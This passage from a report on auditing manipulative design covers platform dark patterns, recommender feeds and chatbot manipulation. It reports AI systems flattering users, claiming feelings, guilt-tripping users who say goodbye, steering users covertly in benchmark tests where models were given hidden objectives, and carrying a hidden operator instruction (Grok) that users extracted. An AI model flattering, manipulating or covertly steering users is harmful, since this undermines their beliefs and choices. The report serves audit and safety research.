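TikTok is the main test of whether European law can deal with such features. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), published on 6 February, named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and TikTok's highly personalised recommender. The Commission's theory is that constantly rewarding users with new content feeds the urge to keep scrolling and puts them into "autopilot mode", which may lead to compulsive use and weaken self-control. The Commission also criticised TikTok's remedies, saying that users can easily dismiss the screen-time reminders and that parental controls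 require time and skill from parents.

Officials reached these views after examining TikTok's risk assessments and internal data, reviewing the scientific literature and interviewing experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. They said TikTok had disregarded warning signs in its own records, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It makes sense for an auditor to request these records, but an auditor can't use them alone to separate the effect of the design from other causes. For example, a teenager who can't sleep may open TikTok at 2 a.m. out of boredom.

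The Commission may not need to separate them. Its findings concern whether TikTok adequately assessed and reduced the risks of its service, which is separate from the ban on manipulative interfaces in Article 25 of the Digital Services Act. A final decision against TikTok on this basis would establish that the company handled a risk badly, without establishing that infinite scroll had manipulated any particular user. The remedies under discussion are still far-reaching. The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender.

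Tamsut (2026) reported in *EU says TikTok's 'addictive design' harms children* that TikTok strongly rejected the accusations. The company could face a fine of up to 6% of its global turnover. The Commission later added preliminary findings on the protection of minors in July 2026 and on the recommender in November. All three sets of findings are provisional, and TikTok can contest them.

Some direct evidence from a live product suggests that autoplay increases viewing and is not only a convenience. In *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors*, Schaffner and colleagues (2025) had Netflix subscribers turn autoplay off and found that they watched less per day and in shorter sessions. The sample was small, and the result may not apply to feeds of short videos. It also leaves open whether viewers were glad of the change.

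### When the feed overrules the user

The newest TikTok findings concern the ranking rather than the interface. In the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026, officials describe a "rabbit hole effect" in which the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of it the feed recommends. They consider this harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, identifies the legal basis as Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act, which require very large platforms to assess and then mitigate such risks.

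Recommenders are meant to give people more of what they watch, so repetition alone is weak evidence of manipulation. A feed that conflicts with a user's explicit request is stronger evidence. Loupia (2026), in *C'est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs*, reports that TikTok may go on recommending weight-loss videos after a user has pressed "Not interested" under one of them. Pressing that button is the clearest way the app allows users to say what they want. If the system gives more weight to what they watch over the next hour, the company has chosen, explicitly or not, to put behaviour ahead of stated wishes.

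Amnesty International had reached similar conclusions from outside the company. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, summarises two Amnesty studies, which found that the feed can draw children who engage with mental-health videos towards depressive and suicidal content. Amnesty also interviewed young people and bereaved parents, who said the feed had made teenagers' depression and self-harm worse. Dittmer is campaigning for tougher rules, although the Commission has now made similar findings. The studies are good evidence of what the feed served. The interviews are serious testimony about harm, but they cannot show how the same teenagers would have fared with another feed or none.

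The finding that X's feed amplifies posts that clash with users' values is better supported, because the researchers could compare that feed with a second one. Neither case shows that users' preferences changed, since a feed can show people posts they dislike for years without making them like those posts.

### Paid places and house brands

Shoppers tend to assume the first result is the best match. Ranking by commission exploits that assumption, and it is most troubling when the site presents itself as a neutral adviser.

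Trivago, which compares hotel prices from different booking sites, told Australians that it would help them find cheap rooms. Australia's consumer regulator took the company to court, where experts examined its ranking algorithm and data. The Federal Court found in 2020 that the algorithm gave heavy weight to the fee each booking site paid Trivago for a click. In about two-thirds of listings, the top offer was more expensive than another available offer. The court later fined Trivago A$44.7 million. Few cases establish the mechanism so firmly, and hardly anyone would dispute using price as the baseline, because two offers for the same room on the same night differ in little else.

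Own-brand placement works in the same way, except that the money stays within the company. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for giving its own price-comparison service a prominent place in search results while demoting its rivals. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. The Commission relied partly on evidence that moving the same result from first to third place cuts its clicks by about half. Because this was a competition case, nobody had to prove that users were deceived. But the evidence shows that position alone can redirect a large share of choices, so auditors of ranked lists don't have to assume it.

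Promoting one's own products and selling placement are not always manipulative. A shop may promote its own coffee, and people can tell roughly what a clearly marked advertisement at the top of a page is. An auditor should look for places where the order departs from the stated criterion, such as price or relevance, in ways that payment or ownership predicts.

### Advertising in chat assistants

The equivalent problem in chatbots is brand bias, which means favouring certain products or companies without good reason. It is harder to see than a misplaced search result because there is no list to scroll through.

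Until recently the main assistants carried little advertising. In January 2026 OpenAI announced a test of ads in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. The ads would appear below the answers, labelled and visually separate. OpenAI promised that advertisers would not influence answers or see conversations, that users could turn off personalisation, and that ads would not appear near sensitive subjects such as health and politics. Google sells ads within the AI answers in its search engine. In December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to personalise the posts and ads they see elsewhere in its apps. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of advertising. Such policies change quickly, so an auditor should save a dated copy of the current policy before testing.

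Some of these promises are easier for an outsider to check than others. Anyone can photograph a label or see whether an ad appears under a question about depression. The promise that ads do not influence answers is much harder to test. An auditor could repeatedly ask the same questions from accounts with and without ads and count how often each brand appears in the answers. Equal counts would not rule out a model that favours advertisers for every user, so it would also help to track the same brands before and after they start advertising. Meta's arrangement raises a different difficulty, because the conversation may contain no ad to label and the influence comes later in another app.

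Labels may also be less effective than their prominence suggests. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a shopping experiment in which "Sponsored" labels did not significantly weaken a chatbot's steering towards paid products.

An AI system can be biased in favour of its operator even when no advertiser is involved. In February 2025, users asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to reveal its standing instructions. They found a line telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the line. This is about as clear as evidence of commercial or political instruction gets, and users found it without special access. Nobody measured whether the line changed any reader's opinion during the short time it was in place.

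### Flattery and claims of feeling

Sycophancy and chatbots' claims to have human feelings rely on people's social habits in conversation. Someone who has just been praised is less inclined to look for faults in the next suggestion, and a user who believes a chatbot is lonely may feel rude ignoring it.

OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025 after ChatGPT began validating harmful and delusional statements. Two years earlier, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a journalist that it loved him and tried to undermine his marriage. Both behaviors came to light through ordinary use. The Bing conversation proves that the system could produce such messages, but not how common they were, because it was a single long exchange with a reporter who was probing the system's limits. Automated benchmarks measure frequency better. DarkBench, one such benchmark, found dark patterns in roughly half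 of its test conversations with 14 models.

So far, most measurements of the effect on users come from laboratory studies. Poonsiriwong and colleagues asked 150 people to plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot whose conversations contained scripted dark patterns. Participants could flag any message that seemed manipulative, but 80% flagged none. Overall, participants flagged 4% of the sycophantic messages and complied with 77% of the accompanying steered recommendations. They flagged 14% of the messages that claimed human emotion or experience and complied with 73% of the accompanying recommendations.

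Those compliance rates do not measure the effect of flattery, because every group in the experiment encountered the scripted patterns and none received the same recommendations from a plain assistant. Perhaps 70% would have followed a plain assistant's recommendations too, since most people who ask for a travel tip hope to use it. The experiment does allow a comparison between groups with and without warnings. Warnings clearly reduced compliance, from 72% without them to 54% when one appeared at the same time as the suspicious message, but participants may have become wary of anything with a warning attached rather than of manipulation itself.

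*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with a similar result. In it, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot that the researchers had given a harmful hidden objective. Those who saw explanations of its tactics and incentives during the chat shifted their beliefs towards that objective 78% less than those who did not. This is good evidence that exposing some kinds of influence weakens them, which matters for the dispute about whether manipulation has to be hidden. But because the researchers supplied the hidden objective, the result does not show how many commercial chatbots have one.

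### Companions that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner. A good time to examine them is when a user says they want to leave, because anything the app does to work against that wish is easy to notice. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) combines an audit of real apps with experiments on people.

For the audit, the researchers had a language model pose as a user, chat with popular apps including Replika, Chai and Character.ai, and then say goodbye. They collected 1,200 replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. Some replies complained that the user was leaving too soon, or implied that the companion would suffer if left alone. Others hinted at something the user would miss by leaving, pressed for an answer to a new question, or ignored the goodbye. In the most extreme kind, the character described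 physically holding the user back. At least one tactic appeared in 37% of the replies.

In the experiments, 3,300 American adults chatted with a companion that the researchers controlled. After participants said goodbye, some received a neutral farewell and others a manipulative one. The manipulative versions produced up to 14 times as much further engagement. That figure calls for some caution because most people stop after a neutral farewell, so even a few extra messages can be many times a baseline near zero. Curiosity and anger explained the extra engagement, while enjoyment did not, so a product team looking only at session length would have counted irritated users as a success.

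The audit and the experiments make a stronger case together than either would alone, but neither covers long-term users. The audit shows that deployed apps send these messages, though a simulated user with no history may get different replies from someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year. The experiments show that such messages can keep people talking, but the participants had no existing attachment to the companion. Only the companies could easily test the effect on long-term users, by sending neutral farewells to a random group of them and comparing how long people in each group stay and whether they come back.

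The audit also does not show whether the companies designed this behaviour or the models learned it in training. Flourish, a wellness app in the audit, produced no manipulative farewells, so companies can evidently build a companion app without them. They may also have a commercial reason to do so. In a final experiment, the same tactics made participants more likely to say that they would abandon the app and criticise it to others, and needy and coercive messages had the strongest effects.

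## Scanning interfaces and conversations automatically

De Freitas and colleagues had 1,200 farewell messages to sort, and a larger audit may have more material than people can read, such as every page of every online shop or every conversation that a popular chatbot holds in a day. Large audits therefore usually begin with software that picks out likely cases for people to check. This is the least laborious way to start, and it covers far more than human readers could. The software's errors matter most when manipulation is rare, because false alarms can then easily outnumber the real cases.

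### Finding dark patterns on screens

To scan an interface, a program first visits its pages, either by following links or by simulating a customer's actions. It saves what appears, including the wording, the size and colour of the buttons, and whether any box is already ticked. A classifier then labels each element as a known type of dark pattern or as none, and a person confirms the results.

In 2019 Arunesh Mathur and colleagues carried out the best-known early scan, using a crawler they built to browse shopping websites as a customer would. According to *Automated detection of dark patterns in cookie banners* (2022), the scan covered about 53,000 product pages from 11,000 shops and found 1,818 dark patterns of 15 types. The software grouped similar text and the researchers read the groups to decide which were dark patterns, so *A Comprehensive Study on Dark Patterns* (2024) calls the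 method semi-automated. The total is best read as a minimum because the crawler worked from text, and a pale grey refusal link beside a bright orange button would not have stood out.

Later systems automated the classification. Researchers usually report their accuracy as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of real patterns that the detector finds):

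$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Dark patterns are easier to detect in wording than in screenshots. *Why is the User Interface a Dark Pattern?* (2024) reports an F1 of 0.966 for a language model trained on text from Mathur's crawl, compared with 0.65 for *AidUI* (2023), which looks for ten patterns in screenshots. UIGuard, which Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023) describe in *Unveiling the Tricks*, does better on mobile apps by combining computer vision with rules about wording. *Detecting Deceptive Dark Patterns in E-commerce Platforms* (2024) gives UIGuard's precision as 0.82 and its recall as 0.77, so nearly one flag in five is wrong and the system misses almost a quarter of the patterns.

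Detection systems score higher on narrower tasks. *DarkDialogs* (Kirkman, Vaniea and Woods, 2023) looked only at cookie consent boxes, which tend to be similar, and classified ten dark patterns with 99% accuracy. Across 10,992 websites, its system collected 2,417 consent boxes and found 3,744 dark patterns, about 1.5 per box. None of these scores can be ranked against the others, because each team used its own test material and list of patterns.

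A flag is more useful if it shows where on the page the problem is. *Automatically Detecting Online Deceptive Patterns* (Nayak, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents AutoBot, a system designed to do this from a screenshot alone. UW–Madison College of Engineering's *New tool illuminates dark website patterns designed to scam you* explains that the source code of many websites is too long for a language model to take in, and that site owners can change or obscure it. It adds that models that work directly from a picture may recognise a pattern but cannot locate it accurately. AutoBot uses a vision model to turn the screenshot into a text document describing the page's design and wording, and a language model to sort what it finds in that document into about two dozen patterns.

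Detection software also has to reach the right screen. *From Exploration to Revelation* (2024) notes that earlier detectors could handle only static patterns and needed people to explore each app by hand. No single page of Amazon's cancellation process, for example, contained the whole obstacle, so a scanner would have had to try to cancel and count the steps to find it. AI agents that operate a browser can now do some of this. In *What You See Is Not What AI Gets* (2026), one such agent takes screenshots while working through a list of ordinary user tasks, and a second model checks each screenshot for deceptive patterns.

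Estimates of how common dark patterns are depend heavily on the method. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *50 Shades of Deceptive Patterns*, ran an automatic detector on 2,000 popular apps and websites and found at least one pattern in 25.7% of the apps and 49% of the websites. A few years earlier, researchers who checked 240 popular apps by hand found at least one in 95% of them. Apps are unlikely to have improved enough to explain the difference. The two teams chose different apps and used different definitions, and people who use an app for several minutes reach screens that a scanner may never open.

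Researchers therefore still normally confirm results by hand. *DECEPTICON* (2025), a study of how dark patterns affect AI agents that browse the web, used a language model to find real pages likely to contain them, and its team then verified each page themselves. They had also tried collecting examples from crowd workers, but found the submissions hard to verify.

### Building a judge for conversations

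A guilt trip can be worded in many ways, so a keyword search of chatbot transcripts finds few of them. Most researchers now use an LLM judge, a language model instructed to label or score another system's output.

The researcher first lists manipulative cues to look for in a message, such as an appeal to guilt, and defines what each one includes and excludes. "False urgency" might cover an unsupported claim that an offer is about to expire, but not a reminder about a real tax deadline. The definitions go into a prompt for a language model, along with a few labelled examples. The prompt asks for a yes or no on each cue and the words that justify each yes, so that a person can check the answer quickly.

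People then label a separate set of conversations without seeing the judge's answers. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) collected 5,401 crowd-worker labels on 499 chatbot replies, as well as some expert labels. They used their judge only for conversations about public policy, the subject they had tested it on. That was sensible, because a judge that recognises scaremongering about a new tax may not be able to tell medical scaremongering from a proper medical warning.

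The simplest way to compare the judge with people is to count how often they agree, but this can be very misleading when a cue is rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of examples on which the judge and a person agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each answers yes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose a person marks 8 out of 100 replies as sycophantic. A judge that always answers no will agree with the person on 92 replies, but chance would also produce 92 agreements, so the judge's kappa is 0.

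The kappa a judge needs depends on its purpose, and it helps to know how well people agree with one another on the same task. The five experts who labelled interface patterns for *What You See Is Not What AI Gets* reached an average pairwise kappa of 0.85. If human labellers reach only 0.4 on a cue, its definition probably needs rewriting before anyone adjusts the judge.

Once agreement between the judge and people is acceptable, the researcher fixes the prompt and model version and runs the judge on all the conversations. Changing either one means repeating the comparison. A classifier of this kind can also run during a conversation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose one from nine freely downloadable models to trigger their warnings.

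### DarkBench: one reply at a time

Researchers use judges most often in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tests given to many models. For *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) assembled 660 prompts in six categories by writing examples, having language models produce more, and reviewing the results. The prompts are designed to elicit bad behaviour. In the "user retention" category, a lonely user asks the chatbot to be a friend. In "sneaking", or altering the sense of a text while rewriting it, the user asks for help with the grammar of a one-sided opinion. "Harmful generation" includes requests such as an essay in praise of starvation diets. Writing that essay would be a safety failure, but it would hardly manipulate the person who asked for it.

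Fourteen models answered each prompt once, which produced 9,240 short conversations. Three LLM judges labelled all of them for the dark pattern being tested, and three people labelled 1,680 examples for comparison. Kran and colleagues' overall dark-pattern rate of 48% matches the labels from one judge, GPT-4o. The other two judges gave lower rates for the same conversations.

| Category | Rate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | Rate, Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | Rate, GPT-4o as judge | Kappa with human labels, lowest to highest judge |
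|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to be human-like | 18% | 40% | 35% | 0.64–0.75 |
| Brand bias | 15% | 19% | 29% | 0.44–0.49 |
| Harmful generation | 56% | 50% | 55% | 0.90–0.98 |
| Sneaking | 49% | 66% | 79% | 0.42–0.56 |
| Sycophancy | 4% | 8% | 13% | 0.27–0.73 |
| User retention | 49% | 73% | 77% | 0.62–0.72 |
| All categories | 32% | 43% | 48% | 0.70–0.75 |

LLM judges do well on harmful generation, where the main question is whether the model complied. They do worse on the categories closest to manipulation. Sneaking has the highest rate, 79%, but GPT-4o's kappa for it was only 0.42. For sycophancy, Gemini agreed with the human labels 89% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.27, and it caught only 35% of the replies that people marked as sycophantic.

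Comparisons between models are more reliable than the rates themselves. All three judges placed Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowest overall, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B highest. One of those judges was Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself, but the other two gave the same result. Favouritism is still a risk, since Gemini was more lenient than the other judges about brand bias in Google's own models. An auditor should avoid relying on a single judge, especially one from the company under audit.

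Kran and colleagues tested 14 models, all now well out of date, without the standing instructions that companies add to their products. DarkBench is therefore more useful as a set of prompts for auditing current products than as a guide to how those products behave.

### CogManip: four turns and a hidden objective

Single replies cannot show pressure building over a conversation. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 four-turn scenarios. In one, someone near retirement who cannot afford any loss is choosing between safe savings and a riskier investment. GPT-4o plays the user. The model under test receives a hidden objective and a description of the user's weaknesses, and writes its private reasoning before every reply.

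GPT-4o also serves as the judge. It receives the reasoning and the replies, and scores each of 15 manipulation strategies from 0 to 10, so a conversation can score up to 150. Of the 13 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30, significantly above the rest. These were among the most capable models in the test, but GPT-5.4 was about as capable and scored lower, so manipulation does not simply increase with ability. The most common strategies were flattery, pretending to share the user's aims, and posing as neutral while steering.

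These scores show how a model pursues a hidden objective, not how often it would manipulate someone unprompted. The judge's instructions also push the scores upward. The judge is told to count even one extra sympathetic sentence as manipulation if the model planned it, to list as many strategies as possible, and not to "give 0 lightly".

Fourteen people scored 1,680 of the conversations, two per conversation. Some gave totals from 0 to 120, while most of the judge's totals lay between 20 and 40, so Yue and colleagues put all the scores on a common scale before comparing them. The correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores was 0.459, which means the judge's scores account for about a fifth of the variation in the human ones. Yue and colleagues call this strong evidence of consistency, citing a tiny p-value, but with so many conversations that shows only that the correlation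 is not zero. A correlation of this size may be enough to compare averages over a thousand conversations, but it is far too weak to support a verdict on any one of them.

CogManip also measures how well the simulated user kept an independent view. This score falls steeply as manipulation scores rise, with a correlation of −0.89. The result is limited evidence that the tactics work, because much of it comes from the test's design. The same judge assigned both scores at the same time, and the simulated user had instructions to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the model touched on a weakness.

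Auditors should test a product with its actual instructions in place, because a benchmark result for the bare model may be a poor guide to how the product behaves. When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its average score for encouraging dependence fell by 1.41 points and its score for emotional blackmail by 1.03. When they told it to push a particular option, prolong the conversation or make the user more dependent, the two scores rose by 0.70 and 0.36. For GPT-5.4, neither change made much difference to how well the simulated user resisted.

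Both benchmarks measure propensity, or how often a system uses manipulative cues. They don't measure efficacy, the change in what people believe or do, because no real users take part. Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of cues did not reliably predict their effect on people, so efficacy can't be inferred from propensity.

### Screening real conversations

A company can run the same kind of judge on its own logs. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic in *Who's in Charge?*, using 1,499,397 randomly chosen consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could leave users with false beliefs, replace their moral judgement with the chatbot's, or lead them to act against their own values.

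This overlaps with manipulation but is broader, because the chatbot doesn't have to use any trick. Someone who repeatedly asks the chatbot for messages to send to a partner, and sends them unchanged, could count. In many of the flagged conversations, the user asked to be told what to think or do.

A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical requests, which left 110,233 conversations, or about 7% of the total. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the severity of each kind of disempowerment in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. To protect privacy, the researchers studied machine-written summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of reading the transcripts.

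The most common severe problem was potential distortion of reality, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Usually, Claude sycophantically confirmed what users already believed, including elaborate stories of persecution, rather than inventing something false. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of problem, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. An overall average hides most of this difference because software makes up such a large share of Claude's use.

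Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% the user seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably underestimates, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

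Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were below average when users appeared to have acted against their values, but above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. People who rate replies aren't typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious answer. Even so, a company that searched for manipulation only among its badly rated conversations would miss many important cases.

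The validation was fairly thin. One person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, for a total of 350 labels. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. But on a four-level scale, one level separates "mild" from "moderate", which is the cutoff for many of the study's results. In a separate check, the small model had discarded about 12% of the conversations that the larger one would have rated moderate or severe.

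Estimates for the rarest categories are the most vulnerable to error. The 50 conversations deliberately included many severe ones, so they don't measure how often the system wrongly flags an ordinary conversation. If it wrongly rated just 1 conversation in 2,000 as severe for reality distortion, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076% rate. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating their rates as precise. They published their prompts, so other companies could run the same analysis. Independent auditors could too, but only if a company gave them access to its logs.

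### What a flag is worth

The arithmetic behind that caution applies to every detector. Suppose a company screens 10,000 conversations, 100 of which are manipulative. Its detector has a sensitivity of 90%, so it catches 90 of them, and it falsely flags 5% of the other 9,900.

| | Manipulative | Not manipulative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
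| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags, or 15%, are real. In general, if $s$ is the sensitivity, $f$ the false-alarm rate and $\pi$ the share of conversations that are manipulative (the base rate), the chance that a flag is correct is

$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The same detector would look far better on a test set in which half the conversations were manipulative, where 95% of its flags would be correct. Many published tests are closer to that proportion than to the one found in real life. The screenshots in the *AidUI* collection, for instance, contain 301 dark patterns and 243 harmless examples. Before relying on a published precision figure, an auditor should check how common the pattern was in the test set.

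An auditor should therefore treat a flag alone as a reason to read the conversation, not as a finding. Screening still saves a lot of work, because about one in every six or seven flagged conversations would be manipulative, compared with one in a hundred conversations picked at random.

Nor is the share of flagged conversations an estimate of how common manipulation is. In the example it is 5.85%, almost six times the true rate. If the detector's error rates are known, a simple correction recovers the right answer:

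$$\frac{0.0585 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} = 0.01$$

But a small error in the false-alarm rate can badly distort the corrected estimate. Assuming a rate of 4% when it is really 5% would give an estimate of just over 2%, double the true figure. When manipulation is rare, the false-alarm rate must therefore be measured on a large sample of ordinary conversations that people have checked.

If flags increase after a product update, the new version may be more manipulative, or it may just have a warmer tone that sets off more false alarms. Checking a random sample of flags from before and after the update would help distinguish these explanations.

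Adding a second judge can remove some false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, both judges would flag about 81 real cases and 25 false ones, so 77% of the remaining flags would be correct. In practice, the improvement will be smaller because two language models working from the same definitions will often misjudge the same conversations.

Once a person has confirmed a flag, a saved screenshot or transcript, with the date and the steps needed to reproduce it, is good evidence that the product displayed the pattern or sent the message. It can also identify the technique, as Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act requires, but it can't show the technique's effect.

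Missed cases are harder to deal with. The ten in the example are among 9,415 unflagged conversations, and a random check of 500 of those would find about 0.5 of them on average. An auditor could easily find none in the sample and still not know whether the detector had missed ten cases or zero.

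## Testing a deployed recommender

A recommender can steer people through which posts it selects and how often it shows them, even if each post is harmless on its own. A scanner that checks single messages can detect a guilt trip but not this kind of influence. To find it, an auditor has to compare whole feeds, and the main difficulty is choosing what to compare them with.

Counting clicks on recommendations probably overstates a recommender's effect, perhaps by a lot. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone who goes to Amazon for winter gloves and clicks on a hat recommended on the same page. A simple count attributes the visit to the hat's page to the recommender, but the shopper might well have searched for a hat anyway. Counts like this had attributed roughly 10–30% of a site's activity to recommendations.

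Test accounts provide evidence of what a system serves to a scripted user, and donated data provide evidence of what it serves to real people. Only an experiment that randomly assigns people to different feeds can show how a feed affects them.

### Building matched test accounts

A test account is one that an auditor runs, often with software, to record what a platform shows a given kind of user. The basic design needs two groups of accounts that are alike except for one trait. Take the complaint that TikTok goes on recommending weight-loss videos after a user has pressed "Not interested". An auditor could test it as follows:

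1. Open ten new accounts with the same stated age, country, language and type of phone, and run them all at the same hours.
2. Have every account follow the same script, such as watching each weight-loss video to the end and skipping most others, until weight-loss videos make up a steady share of the feed.
3. Pick five accounts at random. From then on, these press "Not interested" three seconds into every weight-loss video, while the other five swipe past at the same moment.
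4. Record the next 300 videos on each account, and have people who don't know which account is which label them.
5. Compare the share of weight-loss videos in the two groups.

If the second group watched for longer before swiping in the third step, the auditor could not tell whether the feed was responding to the button or to the viewing time. To test a fixed trait such as age, the auditor would vary it in the first step and keep everything else the same throughout.

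The test uses five accounts per group because accounts with identical histories still receive different recommendations, partly by chance, and the spread among them is the only way to tell how large a difference chance can produce. Suppose weight-loss videos make up 12% of the feed on accounts that press the button and 16% on the rest. If identical accounts range from 8% to 20%, chance could explain the gap. But if all five accounts that press the button show fewer such videos than any of the other five, that is strong evidence that the button has an effect, because only one of the 252 ways to divide ten accounts into two groups of five produces that pattern.

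The auditor should measure sample size in accounts, not videos. Each video recommended to an account depends on what that account did before, so 1,500 videos from five accounts are closer to five observations than to 1,500.

A clear result would show that the button does little for an account that behaves this way, but not how many people use TikTok like that or whether the videos affected anyone. The script is usually the weakest part of the test, because a program that watches only weight-loss videos for six hours may get an alarming feed that no real user has seen.

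### Counterfactual bots on YouTube

That weakness complicated a long argument over whether YouTube's recommendations lead people towards extreme political videos. Audits with scripted accounts found that blindly following the recommendations produced a politically biased selection of videos. Studies of real viewing records found that people's viewing did not, on average, become more radical over time, and closely matched what they read elsewhere online. Neither kind of study could show what the same people would have watched without the recommendations.

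In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) dealt with this by training test accounts on real people's histories. From 15 months of desktop browsing records for a panel of 87,988 Americans, they selected 125 sequences of 120 videos each, 32 from people who watched almost only centrist news and 93 from people who watched a lot of far-right material. Far-right histories were only about 1% of the larger sample, so the researchers deliberately oversampled them.

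For each history, four logged-in bots watched the same first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. The control bot then watched the next 60 videos in the real person's history. The second bot always took the top video in the sidebar, the third picked at random from the first 30 in the sidebar, and the fourth picked at random from the first 15 on the homepage. The team repeated the procedure between two and three times per history on average, to allow for chance variation in the recommendations. In total, the bots watched about 445 days of video.

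The calculation is a subtraction:

$$\text{preference} = y_{\text{user}} - y_{\text{rule}}$$

Here $y_{\text{user}}$ is how partisan the control bot's videos were, and $y_{\text{rule}}$ is the same measure for a bot that only followed recommendations. On average, the rule-following bots ended up with less partisan videos than the control bots, the opposite of what we would expect if the recommender were pushing people towards the extremes. The gap was small for centrist viewing histories and largest for those of the heaviest far-right viewers. Homepage recommendations were more moderate than sidebar ones.

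In another experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate news. Far-right recommendations essentially disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lasted longer on the homepage, especially for bots with a long history. An auditor could use the same design on any platform to measure how quickly a feed responds when a user tries to change it.

This is a much better baseline than a scripted extremist, but the subtraction does not fully isolate preference. The real viewers chose their videos while seeing YouTube's recommendations, so the control bot's path already contains some of the recommender's influence. The rule-following bots also picked videos without regard to content. A real viewer with far-right tastes would choose the most far-right item on the list, and if the system kept such items there because they draw clicks, this method would attribute the result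 to the viewer. The study is good evidence that YouTube's recommender, some years after the company changed it in 2019, did not push passive viewers towards the far right. It is weaker evidence about people who actively choose what to watch, and it doesn't cover other harms, such as keeping people watching longer than they intended.

### Donated feeds

Researchers can also ask users to donate their data. In a data donation, people hand over their own records, either as a file that the platform must supply on request under EU data protection law or as a log from a browser extension. These records come from accounts with years of history, which a test account that imitates a user cannot reproduce.

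For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues collected donated feeds in 2023 as part of a larger experiment. Participants could install an extension that saved the first 100 posts from each of their algorithmic and chronological feeds, then upload the file. Each donor supplied both feeds, so differences between donors could not explain differences between the feeds.

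| Share of posts from or classed as | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| News outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |

The biggest change was that the algorithmic feed had fewer than half as many posts from news outlets, which someone looking only for political bias could have missed. Its average post also had nearly five times as many likes. These differences alone are not evidence of manipulation, since some users would happily trade news for entertainment, but an auditor can use them to decide what to ask users about.

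The study's weak point is its sample of data donors. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, only 784 went on to run the extension. They needed a desktop computer and the Chrome browser, and had to be willing to let researchers record what they saw. The comparison between the two feeds is sound for those people, but people who use X only on a phone may follow different accounts.

Donated records also leave out all the data that the user never saw and only the platform has, including the posts the ranking rejected, the scores it assigned and the results of the company's own experiments.

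### Data access under Article 40

Researchers used to get a lot of platform data through APIs, channels that let software request data automatically. Twitter withdrew free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its CrowdTangle transparency tool the following year (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). A British expert taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

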